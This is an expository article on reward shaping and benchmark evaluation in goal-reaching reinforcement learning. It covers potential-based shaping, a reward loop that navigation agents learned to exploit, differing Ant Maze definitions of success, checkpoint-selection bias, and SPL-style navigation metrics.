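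He compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't, but whose Q-table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, each update changes their tables by the same amount, because the potentials in one learner's rewards match those in the other's starting values. Their entries for every action in state s therefore always differ by Φ(s). Most learners choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, so the two behave identically.

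A potential is a first guess at each state's value, which later experience corrects. The ideal guess is the true value. For a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

It matters whether a wrong guess is too high or too low. Wiewiora notes that if the guesses are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and the task has no randomness, it grows only polynomially. An agent whose guesses are too high lowers its estimate of each action it tries, so it moves on to others. If the guesses are too low, the first action it tries looks better than the rest, and it may keep choosing it. In a maze where the agent loses 1 point for each metre it travels, guesses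 based on straight-line distance are never too low, because the real route is never shorter than the straight line.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this reasoning to deep learning, where a designer cannot easily set the starting values of a neural network. It adds a constant to the potential instead. With Φ = 20 − d, an agent 10 metres from the goal loses 0.10 by standing still, gains 0.89 by stepping a metre forward and loses 1.09 by stepping back. These signs are as intended, but a forward step must be large enough to earn a reward, and an agent that moves forward by 5 centimetres still loses about 0.05. The paper proves that continuous potentials have limits of this kind, and tests the added constant on grids and two simple control tasks.

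Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, ran into trouble with the discount in the shaping term on a much harder task. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at a commanded speed, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a height of 0.6 metres and moving its legs symmetrically. They gave these rewards either directly at each step or as differences in potential. Training was unstable when the shaping term included γ, so they set γ to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the algorithm. This gives up the strict guarantee, but not by much:

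Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first bracket is proper shaping. What remains is a direct reward of one hundredth of the potential.

In ten runs of each version, the potential-based rewards sped up learning only slightly. Their advantage was that the designer didn't have to choose the weights carefully. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its original value, the potential-based versions performed about equally well at every setting. Large direct rewards made the robot concentrate on posture at the expense of running, and the reward for staying upright was especially harmful because a runner has to lean into turns. The robots' average height fits this explanation. It was 0.596 metres with the direct rewards, almost exactly the target, and 0.639 metres with the potential-based ones, which constrained height less.

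### A loop in image-goal navigation

The mistake made with the bicycle reappeared in a subtler form about 25 years later, in image-goal navigation. In this task, an agent in a scanned home receives a photograph and has to find the place where it was taken. The agent can move forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of the place.

A reward known as ZER, after the 2022 method Zero Experience Required by Al-Halah and colleagues, also encourages the agent to face the right way. It consists of:

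- 5 points for stopping within 1 metre of the goal, and another 5 for also facing within 25 degrees of the right direction
- the progress made in geodesic distance, minus 0.01 per step
- a turning reward of θ − θ′ if the agent is within 1 metre after the step, and otherwise 0

*Think before Go* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines θ and θ′ as the angles between the agent's view and the goal view before and after the step. The fault is in the last line. Inside the circle, the penalty for turning away equals the reward for turning back, but outside it, turning carries no penalty.

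Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *OVRL-v2*, found that their agent had learned to exploit this. It entered the circle, turned towards the goal, left, turned back and started again. In the simplest version of this loop, the agent enters with its view exactly opposite to the goal view, and half a turn (π radians) earns 3.14 points:

| Stage | Steps | Turning reward under ZER | After the correction |
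|---|---|---|---|
| Enters, facing the wrong way | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns round inside the circle | 6 | +3.14 | +3.14 |
| Leaves | 1 | 0 | −3.14 |
| Turns round outside the circle | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | +3.14 | 0 |

The progress rewards for entering and leaving cancel, and the 14 steps subtract 0.14 points, so each loop earns a net 3 points. Four loops earn more than the 10 points for a perfect finish, and 71 loops fit in a 1,000-step episode. The optimal behaviour is still wrong with discounting. At γ = 0.99, looping for ever is worth about 22 points from the moment of entry, compared with about 12.5 for turning round once and stopping.

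Yadav and colleagues removed the reward for looping by redefining the angle. Outside the circle, their new angle is always π, the worst possible value. The turning reward at each step is the reduction in this angle, wherever the agent is. An agent that leaves the circle therefore loses all the reward it gained by turning inside it, as the last column shows. Apart from the missing γ, the new reward is a difference of potentials.

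With the old reward, the largest agent began to loop after about 300 million training steps. Its training reward rose sharply, while its success rate and SPL fell. With the new reward, performance kept improving.

| Agent | Reward | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | ZER | 60.6% | 27.9% |
| Smaller network | Corrected | 59.9% | 33.5% |
| Larger, pretrained network | ZER | 76.5% | 44.1% |
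| Larger, pretrained network | Corrected | 82.0% | 58.7% |

These figures come from the point in training when each agent's success rate was highest, so they probably understate the harm to an agent that trains to the end. The smaller network's success rate hardly depended on the reward. Yadav and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the fault because it appears only in large enough experiments.

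The old reward is still in use. Li and colleagues trained on it in 2026 and reported that it leaves agents prone to short-range oscillation and backtracking. They attribute this to the lack of an explicit penalty for wasted movement, which is a different explanation from the loop above. Outside the 1-metre circle, an agent that steps forward, turns round, steps back and turns round again gets no net reward for progress and loses only 0.14 points over its 14 steps. This reward therefore hardly discourages going back and forth, though unlike the bicycle's reward, it doesn't encourage it.

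They added a penalty for distance travelled and another for returning to places already visited. These penalties are meant to change which policy is best, so the shaping theorem does not cover them.

| Added penalty | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.36% | 66.21% |
| Revisits only | 91.62% | 70.62% |
| Distance travelled only | 91.43% | 68.13% |
| Both | 94.00% | 71.15% |

Either penalty alone shortened the routes but lowered the success rate by almost two percentage points. Li and colleagues also warn that if the penalties apply from the start of training, an agent that can't yet find goals may learn to stay put. They therefore train with the old reward first and add the penalties later.

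### Paying only once

Another way to prevent loops is to reward the same progress only once. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*. Their agents travel through linked street photographs of London, Paris and New York, and reach a goal by getting within 100 metres of it. They then receive a new goal and a reward, which is larger for longer journeys. To make learning easier, the agents also receive a fraction of this reward early, rising from 0 at 200 metres from the goal to 1 at 100 metres.

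Two rules limit the early rewards. An agent can earn a reward at each photograph's location only once, and only if it is getting closer to the goal. Mirowski and colleagues introduced these rules to stop agents from collecting early rewards around the goal instead of going to it. The second rule alone would have left the same flaw as in the bicycle's rewards, since an agent could retreat without penalty and earn the same rewards again on its next approach. The first rule limits the total an agent can collect.

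That limit is still quite high. On a straight street with a photograph every 10 metres, about the average spacing, the early rewards between 190 and 110 metres from the goal add up to 4.5 times the reward for arriving. An agent could collect more by zigzagging through side streets, though this would delay its next goal. Mirowski and colleagues found that a larger zone of early rewards made the task easier to learn, but they kept the zone small and started training with nearby goals instead. They worried that agents would follow the rising rewards without learning to read the description of the goal. They also left the early rewards out of their reported scores.

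A stricter version pays only for a new closest approach. If m is the agent's smallest distance to the goal so far in the episode, the reward is

r = max(0, m − d′)

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the closest distance reached. The bicycle on its 50-metre circle would earn about 50 points on the first lap and nothing afterwards. A robot behind a wall would not be penalized for taking the detour, but it would receive no guidance along the way, because the reward stays at zero until the robot gets closer to the goal than it has been before. The reward also depends on where the agent has already been, so two visits to the same spot can earn different amounts. The agent can predict its reward only if it observes or remembers m.

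This reward also does not penalise a robot for leaving the goal. In the earlier corridor example, the robot that overshoots comes within 0.2 metres of the goal and earns 2.8 points, the one that creeps up earns 2.6 and the one that stops short earns 2.4. The overshooting robot ranks first even though it finishes a metre past the goal. A closest-approach reward therefore suits a test that counts success as soon as the robot comes within the tolerance, but not one that checks where the robot ends up.

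## Ant Maze: one benchmark name, many definitions of success

Ant Maze is one of the most widely used tests of goal-reaching. A simulated robot with four legs and eight motors must walk round a wall to a goal. Researchers have changed the maze, the reward, the tolerance and the moment of measurement while keeping the name. Published results differ, for example, on whether a robot succeeds if it touches the goal and then walks on. A robot with a success rate of 99 per cent on one version can therefore be less precise than a robot with a rate of 55 per cent on another.

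### HIRO's corridor

In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) adapted an older maze to test their method, HIRO. Their maze is a U-shaped corridor 8 units wide. The ant starts at (0, 0), and the test goal is at (0, 16), directly behind a wall 8 units thick. The straight-line distance is 16 units, but the shortest path around the wall is about 33, even for a robot with no width. The reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. Every episode lasts 500 steps, even if the ant falls over, and counts as a success if the ant is within 5 units of the goal at the last step.

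HIRO trains two policies together. Every few steps, the higher one sets a new subgoal, which is a desired change in the position of the ant's body and limbs. The lower one moves the legs, and its reward is the negative distance to that subgoal. Both policies learn from distances, but the lower one mostly handles short distances, where a wall is less likely to be in the way.

Nachum and colleagues trained HIRO ten times from scratch, for 10 million steps each time. The best policy from each run succeeded in 99 per cent of tests on average, with a standard error of 1 point. Five of the six rival methods and variants in the comparison scored zero, and the sixth scored 16 per cent. A single policy without the hierarchy made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues also gave one rival both sparse and distance rewards, and found that the distance reward didn't help much because the rival often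 settled quickly into a local optimum.

These failures look mostly like learning traps. An ant pressed against the near side of the wall is about 12 units from the goal. On the shortest route round, its straight-line distance also averages about 12, because the ant first moves away from the goal but then has a long final approach. Without discounting, the trip therefore earns about as much reward per step as waiting, and each step after arrival earns more. Discounting reduces the advantage of making the trip. With γ = 0.99 at every step, a rough calculation suggests that the ant has to get round within about 200 steps to do better than waiting. HIRO's higher policy applies the same 0.99 only once per decision, and each decision covers several steps, so it gives later rewards much more weight. That may be part of its advantage over a single policy.

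A tolerance of 5 units is large for this corridor. The goal is at the centre of the corridor's last square, which measures 8 by 8, and a circle of radius 5 covers about 97 per cent of that square. The ant therefore succeeds if it finishes anywhere in the square except the corners. It can't succeed from the other side of the wall, where the nearest point is 12 units from the goal. The test shows whether an ant got round the wall, which is what Nachum and colleagues wanted to know, but it hardly measures how accurately the ant can stop.

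In training, the program instead draws goals at random from the whole 24-by-24 area, including the wall, which fills two of its nine squares. So in about 22 per cent of training episodes the ant cannot reach its goal, and the best it can do is stand at the nearest open spot. This doesn't affect the reported success rate, since every test uses the same reachable goal.

### Later versions

Many researchers know the task from D4RL, a collection of recorded runs for offline learning, in which an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recordings. OGBench, a later benchmark for offline learning, also has ant mazes. The Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze*, part of the Gymnasium-Robotics software library, is a rewritten version of the D4RL task.

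Other researchers have built their own mazes. *DMC-VB* (Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of ant mazes to test how well agents learn from camera images. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) tested an exploration method on three mazes of increasing difficulty. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) compared variants of contrastive reinforcement learning, which uses no distance reward.

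| Version | Mazes | Reward | Success | What ends an episode early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | One U-shaped corridor | Minus straight-line distance | Within 5 units at the last step | Nothing |
| Farama Foundation | U-shaped, "Big" and "Hardest" | Sparse (1 or 0), or minus straight-line distance | Within 0.5 | Arrival (optional) |
| Ortiz and colleagues | Seven, from an empty room to several obstacles | Minus geodesic distance, scaled to lie between −1 and 0 | Contact with the goal | Contact with the goal |
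| Cho and Tran | Three | 1 for arriving, −1 for jumping or turning over | Within 0.5 | Jumping or turning over |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | U-shaped, "Big" and "Hardest" | No distance reward | Within 0.5 at any step | Nothing |

Trott and colleagues used a tolerance of 1, and their ants never reached the goal with a plain distance reward. Reducing the tolerance from 5 units to 0.5 shrinks the area in which the ant succeeds by a factor of 100, although the sizes of the ant and the corridor also matter.

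The choice of starts and goals also changes the difficulty. Cho and Tran always use the same start and a distant goal. Ortiz and colleagues place both at random, so some episodes begin close to the goal. *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and Shin, 2021) uses a U-shaped maze with a fixed start and a W-shaped one in which the ant may start anywhere except at the goal. In the Farama Foundation's mazes, the user can fix the start and the goal or let the program choose them, and the program then shifts each by up to 0.25 metres in both directions. A success rate averaged over random goals includes easy ones, so it can rise because the ant has improved at short trips.

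Ant mazes also differ in ways that a table of rewards and tolerances leaves out. Nachum and colleagues reduced their ant's motor strength to a fifth of the standard value. Their simulator advances 0.1 seconds per step, so 500 steps last 50 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the Farama Foundation's ant, which acts 20 times per second.

The task can also change between versions of the same software. The Farama Foundation's list of changes for version 4 describes two repairs. Before the first repair, the program computed the reward after resetting the goal, apparently because the function that checked for arrival also chose the next goal. The program therefore judged an ant that arrived by its distance from a new goal, so the sparse reward was always zero and an agent could not learn from it. The second repair added a missing scale factor, without which the ant could start inside the goal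 area and succeed without moving. Because both faults affected results, any result from this library needs a version number.

Published success rates for Ant Push, another of HIRO's tasks, differ widely. A movable block stands between the ant and its goal. If the ant heads straight for the goal, it pushes the block into the passage and closes it, so it must first go round to the left and push the block aside. This mistake is worse than entering a dead end, because the ant may be unable to undo it within the episode. HIRO succeeded in 92 per cent of tests, with success defined as being within 5 units of the goal at the last step. On a similar task with a tolerance of 0.5, the four methods that Swaminathan and colleagues tested reached the goal at least once in 20 to 51 per cent of episodes. The newer methods may be worse at this task, or just as good but measured by a much stricter test. We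 can't tell which from these results, because the reward, simulator and training budget also differ.

### An ant that had to jump

Cho and Tran gave their agents 1 point for reaching the goal and nothing on the way. They raised the tolerance from 0.35, which they describe as the default, to 0.5, because at 0.35 the ant had to make unnatural jumps to reach the goal and the mazes became much harder. They also ended the episode with a penalty of 1 point whenever the centre of the ant's torso was less than 0.35 or more than 1.00 above the ground, so that the ant would learn to walk properly first.

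However, the Farama Foundation's documentation for this task gives a tolerance of 0.5, not 0.35, both for the sparse reward and for ending the episode. Its list of changes mentions a goal radius of 0.45. Cho and Tran might have used a version of the code that differs from the documentation, or confused the tolerance with their own minimum torso height, which is also 0.35. If the documentation is right, their relaxed task has the standard tolerance, but if the tolerance really was 0.35, they doubled the area of the target.

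The jumping is plausible in either case. A walking ant moves its torso in strides, and bringing it within 0.35 metres of a point may take finer control than the ant needs anywhere else in the maze. A leap that happens to cross the target earns the same reward as a careful approach. The designer wanted an ant that walks, but the sparse reward did not favour walking until Cho and Tran added the penalty. Because they changed the tolerance at the same time, it is unclear how much each change contributed.

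The smallest tolerance is not necessarily the best. A tighter test excludes ants that stop in the wrong place, but it can also favour odd behaviour, such as a leap that brings the measured point of the body inside the circle for an instant. Requiring the ant to stay inside for some time would exclude the leap but still pass a clumsy walker that eventually settles there.

### Arriving and staying

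Swaminathan and colleagues used 1,000-step episodes that continue after the ant reaches the goal area. They measured the success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the ant enters the goal area at least once, and "time near goal", which is the average number of steps it spends inside.

In ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning, the policy receives the goal's coordinates. Swaminathan and colleagues instead gave it the direction and distance of the goal in the abstract space that the method learns, where the direction can lead round a wall. During training, their full method also sends the ant to waypoints, which it picks from places the ant has already visited. They tested each of the two changes separately as well, with five training runs for every method. In the U-shaped maze, the final results were as follows, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

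| Method | Reached the goal at least once | Steps near the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive learning | 40.8 ± 10.2% | 261 ± 77 |
| With waypoints only | 49.8 ± 4.2% | 253 ± 52 |
| With direction only | 46.2 ± 7.8% | 270 ± 40 |
| With both | 55.0 ± 13.3% | 238 ± 76 |

The full method ranks first on success rate but last on the number of steps spent near the goal. If we divide those steps by the success rate, an ant trained with the full method spent about 430 steps near the goal per successful episode, compared with about 640 for ordinary contrastive learning.

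The intervals overlap in both columns, so the orderings are uncertain. The difference in success rate between the full method and the ordinary one is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is borderline evidence with five runs each. The difference in time near the goal is only about 0.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Swaminathan and colleagues provide better evidence for the explanation than for either ranking. After first reaching the goal, the ordinary ants spent an average of 87 per cent of their remaining steps in the goal area (77 to 93 per cent across the five runs). With the full method, the average was 66 per cent (60 to 77).

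These figures also allow a guess at the result under HIRO's rule, which counts success only at the last step. If an ant's chance of being in the goal area at the last step equals the share of time it spends there after arriving, the full method would score 55.0 × 0.66, or about 36 per cent, and the ordinary method 40.8 × 0.87, or about 35 per cent. The full method's 14-point lead would almost vanish, though the ants, maze and tolerance would be the same. If the episode ended on arrival, as it can in the Farama Foundation's version, nobody could observe how long the ants stay in the goal area.

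The earlier workshop version of this work, *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses time near the goal as its main measure. One of its experiments illustrates Anderson and colleagues' objection to counting first arrivals. Without further training, the researchers replaced the ant's chosen actions with random ones for 10 steps in every 100. In the U-shaped maze, this raised the share of episodes in which the ant reached the goal from 59 to 70 per cent for the full method and from 45 to 59 per cent for the ordinary one.

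The random movements may have freed stuck ants, which would be a benefit if only arrival matters. They may also have helped ants near the goal cross the boundary by chance. The experiment used three training runs, and the effect was not general. In the "Hardest" maze, the random actions lowered the ordinary method's success rate by about 5 points. Still, this kind of success rate can rise without the ant learning anything about the goal.

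### A reasonable reward and no arrivals

Ortiz and colleagues found a larger gap between reward and success. Their reward is −d/D, where d is the geodesic distance from the ant to the goal and D is the largest such distance in the maze. Geodesic distance accounts for walls, which removes the usual reason for an ant to end up on the wrong side of one.

Ortiz and colleagues first trained ants with this reward, using exact information about positions and speeds. They then trained other agents to imitate recordings of these ants from camera images alone. For some of these agents, they trained the image-processing network on a separate task before the imitation began. One such network learned to predict a compressed version of the next image from the current image and action. The agent that used this network never reached the goal in any maze, though it often earned a reasonable reward.

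This is possible because the reward depends on the ant's distance from the goal and the starts are random. An ant that begins close to its goal and stays put can lose fewer points than one that successfully crosses the whole maze. For example, an ant that waits for 1,000 steps at 5 per cent of the maximum distance loses 50 points, while one that starts at the maximum distance and walks steadily to the goal in 200 steps loses about 100. The expert ants lost 66 points on average in the mazes with a single obstacle.

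The reward also includes no bonus for touching the goal. An ant that stops just short of it loses very little reward at each step, so the loss becomes large only over a long episode. For these reasons, Ortiz and colleagues also report the share of episodes in which the ant reached the goal and its average speed towards the goal in those episodes. Neither figure depends directly on how far away the ant started, although a nearby goal is easier to reach.

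This agent learned by imitation and never optimised the reward, so it was not exploiting the reward. It scored highly because performance was measured by a distance reward. Its success rate of zero made the failure obvious, but the agent would have seemed partly competent from the reward alone.

### Subtracting 1 from the reward

Researchers who train on D4RL's ant mazes often subtract 1 from every reward first, so the sparse reward is −1 at each step outside the tolerance and 0 inside it. Kim and colleagues define the rewards for their sparse tasks this way from the start, although their agents learn by making new attempts rather than from a fixed dataset like D4RL's. Their method guides the ant towards landmarks chosen from places it has visited. On their sparse Ant Maze, the method succeeded in 65.1 per cent of tests, compared with 17.6 per cent for the best earlier method.

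If the episode continues and the ant goes on earning points at the goal, the shift only subtracts a constant from every return. It has a larger effect if the episode ends on arrival. An ant that arrives at its Nth step originally has a return of

γᴺ⁻¹

After the shift, it loses 1 point at each of the first N − 1 steps, which gives

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻²) = −(1 − γᴺ⁻¹) / (1 − γ)

The new return is therefore (old return − 1) / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this multiplies every difference between returns by 100. When the ant is 500 steps from the goal, getting one step closer originally increases its return by about 0.00007, a difference that a neural network can hardly represent. After the shift, the increase is about 0.007, which gives the learning algorithm a much larger signal. The formula preserves the order of all returns, so the best policy stays the same.

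Cho and Tran handle the same difficulty by setting γ = 0.9999 in their ant mazes. This discounts a reward of 1 received after 1,000 steps to 0.90, whereas γ = 0.99 would discount it to 0.00004.

Subtracting 1 from every reward can do harm if an episode can end in ways other than reaching the goal. In Cho and Tran's version, an ant that turns over loses 1 point and the episode stops. An ant that stands still earns 0, so turning over is worse. After the subtraction, turning over at the first step would give a total of −2, while standing still forever would give −100 at γ = 0.99. An ant that couldn't find the goal would then do best to turn over immediately.

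The shift also turns the network's starting values, which are usually close to zero, from low estimates into very high ones. As with Wiewiora's starting values, high estimates encourage exploration in an agent that makes its own attempts. In offline learning the agent can't try anything, so an action missing from the recordings may keep its high estimate. Offline algorithms already need to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and the shift makes that more important.

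The reward shift should not affect a published success rate, which is the same under both rewards, but it does change the return. An ant that reaches the goal at step 300 has an undiscounted return of 1 under the original reward and −299 after the shift. A paper that reports returns must therefore state which reward they come from.

### Fifty episodes and the best checkpoint

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of test episodes. If an ant's true success rate is p and the tester runs n independent episodes, the standard error is

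√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true success rate of 90 per cent and 50 episodes, the number Nachum and colleagues used in each evaluation, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points. An observed score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with true rates from about 79 to 96 per cent. When two methods each score around 90 per cent on 50 episodes, the standard error of the difference is 6 points, so a 5-point lead is very weak evidence that one method is better. With 30 episodes, the standard error of a single score is 5.5 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 900 episodes.

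More episodes reduce only the uncertainty about one trained policy. Training again with different random numbers may produce a much better or worse policy. In the U-shaped maze, the five runs of Swaminathan and colleagues' full method had a standard deviation of about 11 points. On one of their robot-arm tasks, the five runs of ordinary contrastive learning ended with success rates of 0.4, 48.8, 1.2, 53.9 and 39.5 per cent. The average, 28.8 per cent, isn't close to any of them, and only more training runs can make such an average reliable.

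The choice of which checkpoint (saved version of the policy) to report also biases results. Nachum and colleagues evaluated each run every 50,000 steps, or 200 times in 10 million steps, and reported the best policy. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. Suppose an ant reaches a true success rate of 90 per cent halfway through training and stays there. In each of the remaining 100 evaluations of 50 episodes, it has about a 3.4 per cent chance of at least 49 successes. If the evaluations are independent, it has about a 97 per cent chance of scoring that high at least once, and its expected best score is 98.7 per cent.

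If HIRO's 99 per cent is the highest evaluation from each run, it could come from an ant that succeeds nine times in ten or from one that almost never fails. Averaging over ten training runs doesn't fix this, because picking the highest evaluation raises every run's score. HIRO's advantage over its rivals is still clear, because this selection can't give a useless policy a high score, and most of the rivals scored zero even with it.

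The bias is larger for policies with middling success rates and for tests with few episodes. In their main results, Ortiz and colleagues report the best of 20 evaluations with 30 episodes each. Under that rule, an agent with a true success rate of 50 per cent would have a reported score of about 67 per cent on average.

Swaminathan and colleagues report the last checkpoint instead, which avoids this bias but may measure a policy when it is performing unusually badly. They also give earlier results, which show how much the choice matters. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated humanoid in place of the ant, ordinary contrastive learning reached the goal in 9.8 per cent of episodes after 10 million steps and in none after 100 million. The full method reached it in 13.4 per cent after 50 million steps and ended at 8.4 per cent. Only the full method has any success in the final results, but the best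 listed scores are closer, at 13.4 per cent for the full method and 9.8 per cent for ordinary contrastive learning, with intervals of around 10 points on each.

Both rules have reasonable uses. Someone who wants a working robot will save and use the best policy, while a researcher checking whether a training method is stable will care about performance at the end of the run. Researchers can also avoid the bias in the best score by choosing the checkpoint with one set of test episodes and then measuring its success rate on a new set.

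### What a comparable number needs

Success rates on Ant Maze from two papers are comparable only if both papers describe the task and the measurement in enough detail. The task description should include the map and its scale, the software version, the robot's body and motor strength, the starts and goals in both training and testing, the episode length in seconds, everything that can end an episode early, and the training reward, including any constant added to it.

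To explain how it measured success, a paper has to state the tolerance, the kind of distance, and whether the ant must be within the tolerance at any step, at the last step or for some length of time. It also has to state the number of training runs, the number of test episodes in each, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint. Stated this way, HIRO's headline result is that 99 per cent of episodes ended within 5 units of a fixed goal in a corridor 8 units wide, after 50 simulated seconds, for the best policy in each of ten training runs.

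Researchers could make many of these choices less important by publishing the ant's distance from the goal at every step of every test episode. Anyone could then apply a tolerance of 5, 1 or 0.5 to the same runs and score them by arrival, final position or time near the goal. An episode that ends on arrival does not show whether the ant would have stayed, so test episodes should continue after arrival, even if training episodes do not.

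## Robots in scanned homes: stopping within 0.2 metres of a point

Research groups in indoor navigation once each defined the task and the score for themselves, a problem also found in work with Ant Maze. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues formed a working group to agree on common rules. The simplest task they defined is PointGoal navigation, in which an agent must reach a given point, such as one 5 metres north and 10 metres east of its starting position. In the usual version, the agent has never seen the building and has no map.

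Researchers often run this task in Habitat, a simulator that can load 3D scans of real homes and offices. The agent is a cylinder with a camera, and it has four actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, and stop. In the standard version, it also has an ideal sensor that gives its exact position and direction.

### The stop action and the tolerance

Under Anderson and colleagues' stop rule, an episode succeeds only if the agent chooses to stop within the tolerance. The agent fails if it crosses the goal and keeps going, or if time runs out while it is on the goal without having chosen to stop.

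How hard the rule is to meet depends on the agent's sensors. An agent with an ideal position sensor can calculate its distance from the goal at every step and only has to stop when that distance is within 0.2 metres. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, point out that this makes recognising the goal trivial.

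The Habitat Challenge, an annual contest, used a tolerance of 0.2 metres in 2019. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) says the contest's agents were cylinders with a radius of 0.1 metres, so the tolerance was one body width, half of what Anderson and colleagues recommended. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) uses a wider agent and a tolerance of 0.36 metres, which it describes as twice the agent's radius, or again one body width. It seems that the recommended "twice the width" became "twice the radius" at some point.

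The length of a step also limits how small the tolerance can be. An agent that drives straight over the goal in steps of 0.25 metres may come no closer than 0.125 metres at the end of any step. A tolerance of 0.2 metres leaves some room for error, but with a tolerance of 0.1 metres the agent would sometimes have to manoeuvre to get close enough.

### Two centimetres and a score of zero

The working group's main score is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

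SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of test episodes, and Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails. ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Without the maximum in the formula, an agent that stopped 0.2 metres early on a perfect route would score slightly more than 1.

Suppose two agents each travel 12 metres towards a goal that is 10 metres away by the shortest path. The one that stops 0.19 metres from the goal scores 10/12, or 0.83, while the one that stops 0.21 metres away scores 0.

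Batra and colleagues list this as a known problem with SPL, since an agent that barely misses the goal scores the same as one that never moves. They describe three others:

- **Variance.** If an agent always takes the same 12-metre path but stops inside the tolerance only half the time, its scores jump between 0.83 and 0. The standard error of its average is 0.11 after 15 episodes, and it takes about 1,700 episodes to reduce this to 0.01.
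- **Turning in place.** Turning adds nothing to the path length, so an agent can spend 36 actions on a full turn to look around without losing any SPL.
- **Path length.** A detour of half a metre lowers the score to 0.80 on a 2-metre route but only to 0.98 on a 20-metre route. SPL therefore can't be compared between datasets with different typical distances.

Datta and colleagues proposed SoftSPL, which replaces success with the share of the distance that the agent has covered:

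SoftSPL = (1 − final distance / starting distance) × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

The two agents above would score 0.818 and 0.816. Datta and colleagues needed a score like this because they had taken away the ideal position sensor. Some of their agents had to estimate their own movement from camera images, and often stopped in the wrong place. Their results in simulation, with motors that work perfectly, include:

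| Agent | Success rate | SPL | SoftSPL | Average final distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 | 1.57 |
| Learned estimate of its movement | 53.5% | 0.508 | 0.813 | 0.96 |
| Conventional mapping and planning | 70.8% | 0.478 | 0.584 | 1.18 |
| Ideal position sensor | 94.8% | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.39 |

The first agent scores very low on success rate and SPL, but it usually gets most of the way to the goal. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) suggests reading SPL as a measure of how well an agent knows its position and SoftSPL as a measure of how well it navigates, and the table is consistent with that interpretation.

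SoftSPL can also rank a robot that rarely reaches the goal above one that usually does. When Datta and colleagues added realistic motor errors, the conventional system still succeeded in 70.0 per cent of episodes, and the best version of their own agent in 6.0 per cent. But their agent had the higher SoftSPL, at 0.576 against 0.301, because the conventional system took long routes. SoftSPL also depends on the starting distance. An agent that takes the right route but stops 1 metre short scores 0.97 if the goal was 30 metres away at the start and 0.5 if it was 2 metres away.

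Another fix is to measure time instead of distance. In *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021) divide the shortest time in which a given robot could reach the goal by the time it actually took, and again give failures a score of 0. The shortest route is often not the fastest, because a robot that follows it exactly may have to stop at each corner to turn.

Suppose a robot can drive at 0.25 metres per second and turn at 10 degrees per second. The shortest route goes 4 metres to a corner, turns through 90 degrees and continues another 4 metres. A robot that stops to turn takes 41 seconds. One that swings slightly wide and turns while driving travels about 8.3 metres but takes only 33 seconds. The slower robot gets an SPL of 1 and the faster one gets 0.97. If 33 seconds is the best possible time, the slower robot gets 0.81 on the new score and the faster one gets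 1.

This repair requires calculating the fastest route for each type of robot, which is harder than finding the shortest path. Yokoyama and colleagues wrote a program to do this for robots that can turn while moving. They also tested such an agent on a real robot, and its journeys were 35 per cent faster than those of an agent that had to stop before turning, although both had the same top speeds.

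### A nearly perfect agent

The usual training reward for PointGoal navigation has three parts. In the version that Wijmans and colleagues used for DD-PPO, they are:

- **Progress:** the reduction in geodesic distance to the goal at each step
- **Step cost:** a deduction of 0.01 per step
- **Success bonus:** 2.5 times the episode's SPL, which the agent receives at the end

Datta and colleagues use a fixed success bonus of 1 instead. In both versions, the progress rewards add up to the total distance gained.

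Suppose the two agents in the earlier example each move forward 48 times, turn 20 times and then stop. Without discounting, they receive:

| Stops at | Progress | Step cost | Success bonus | Total reward | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 m | 9.81 | −0.69 | 2.08 | 11.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.21 m | 9.79 | −0.69 | 0 | 9.10 | 0 |

The reward gives much more credit than SPL does for stopping just outside the success threshold, which helps an agent that is still learning. It also penalises turning in place, deducting 0.36 points for a full turn. But it has no penalty for collisions, so an agent that hits something loses only time.

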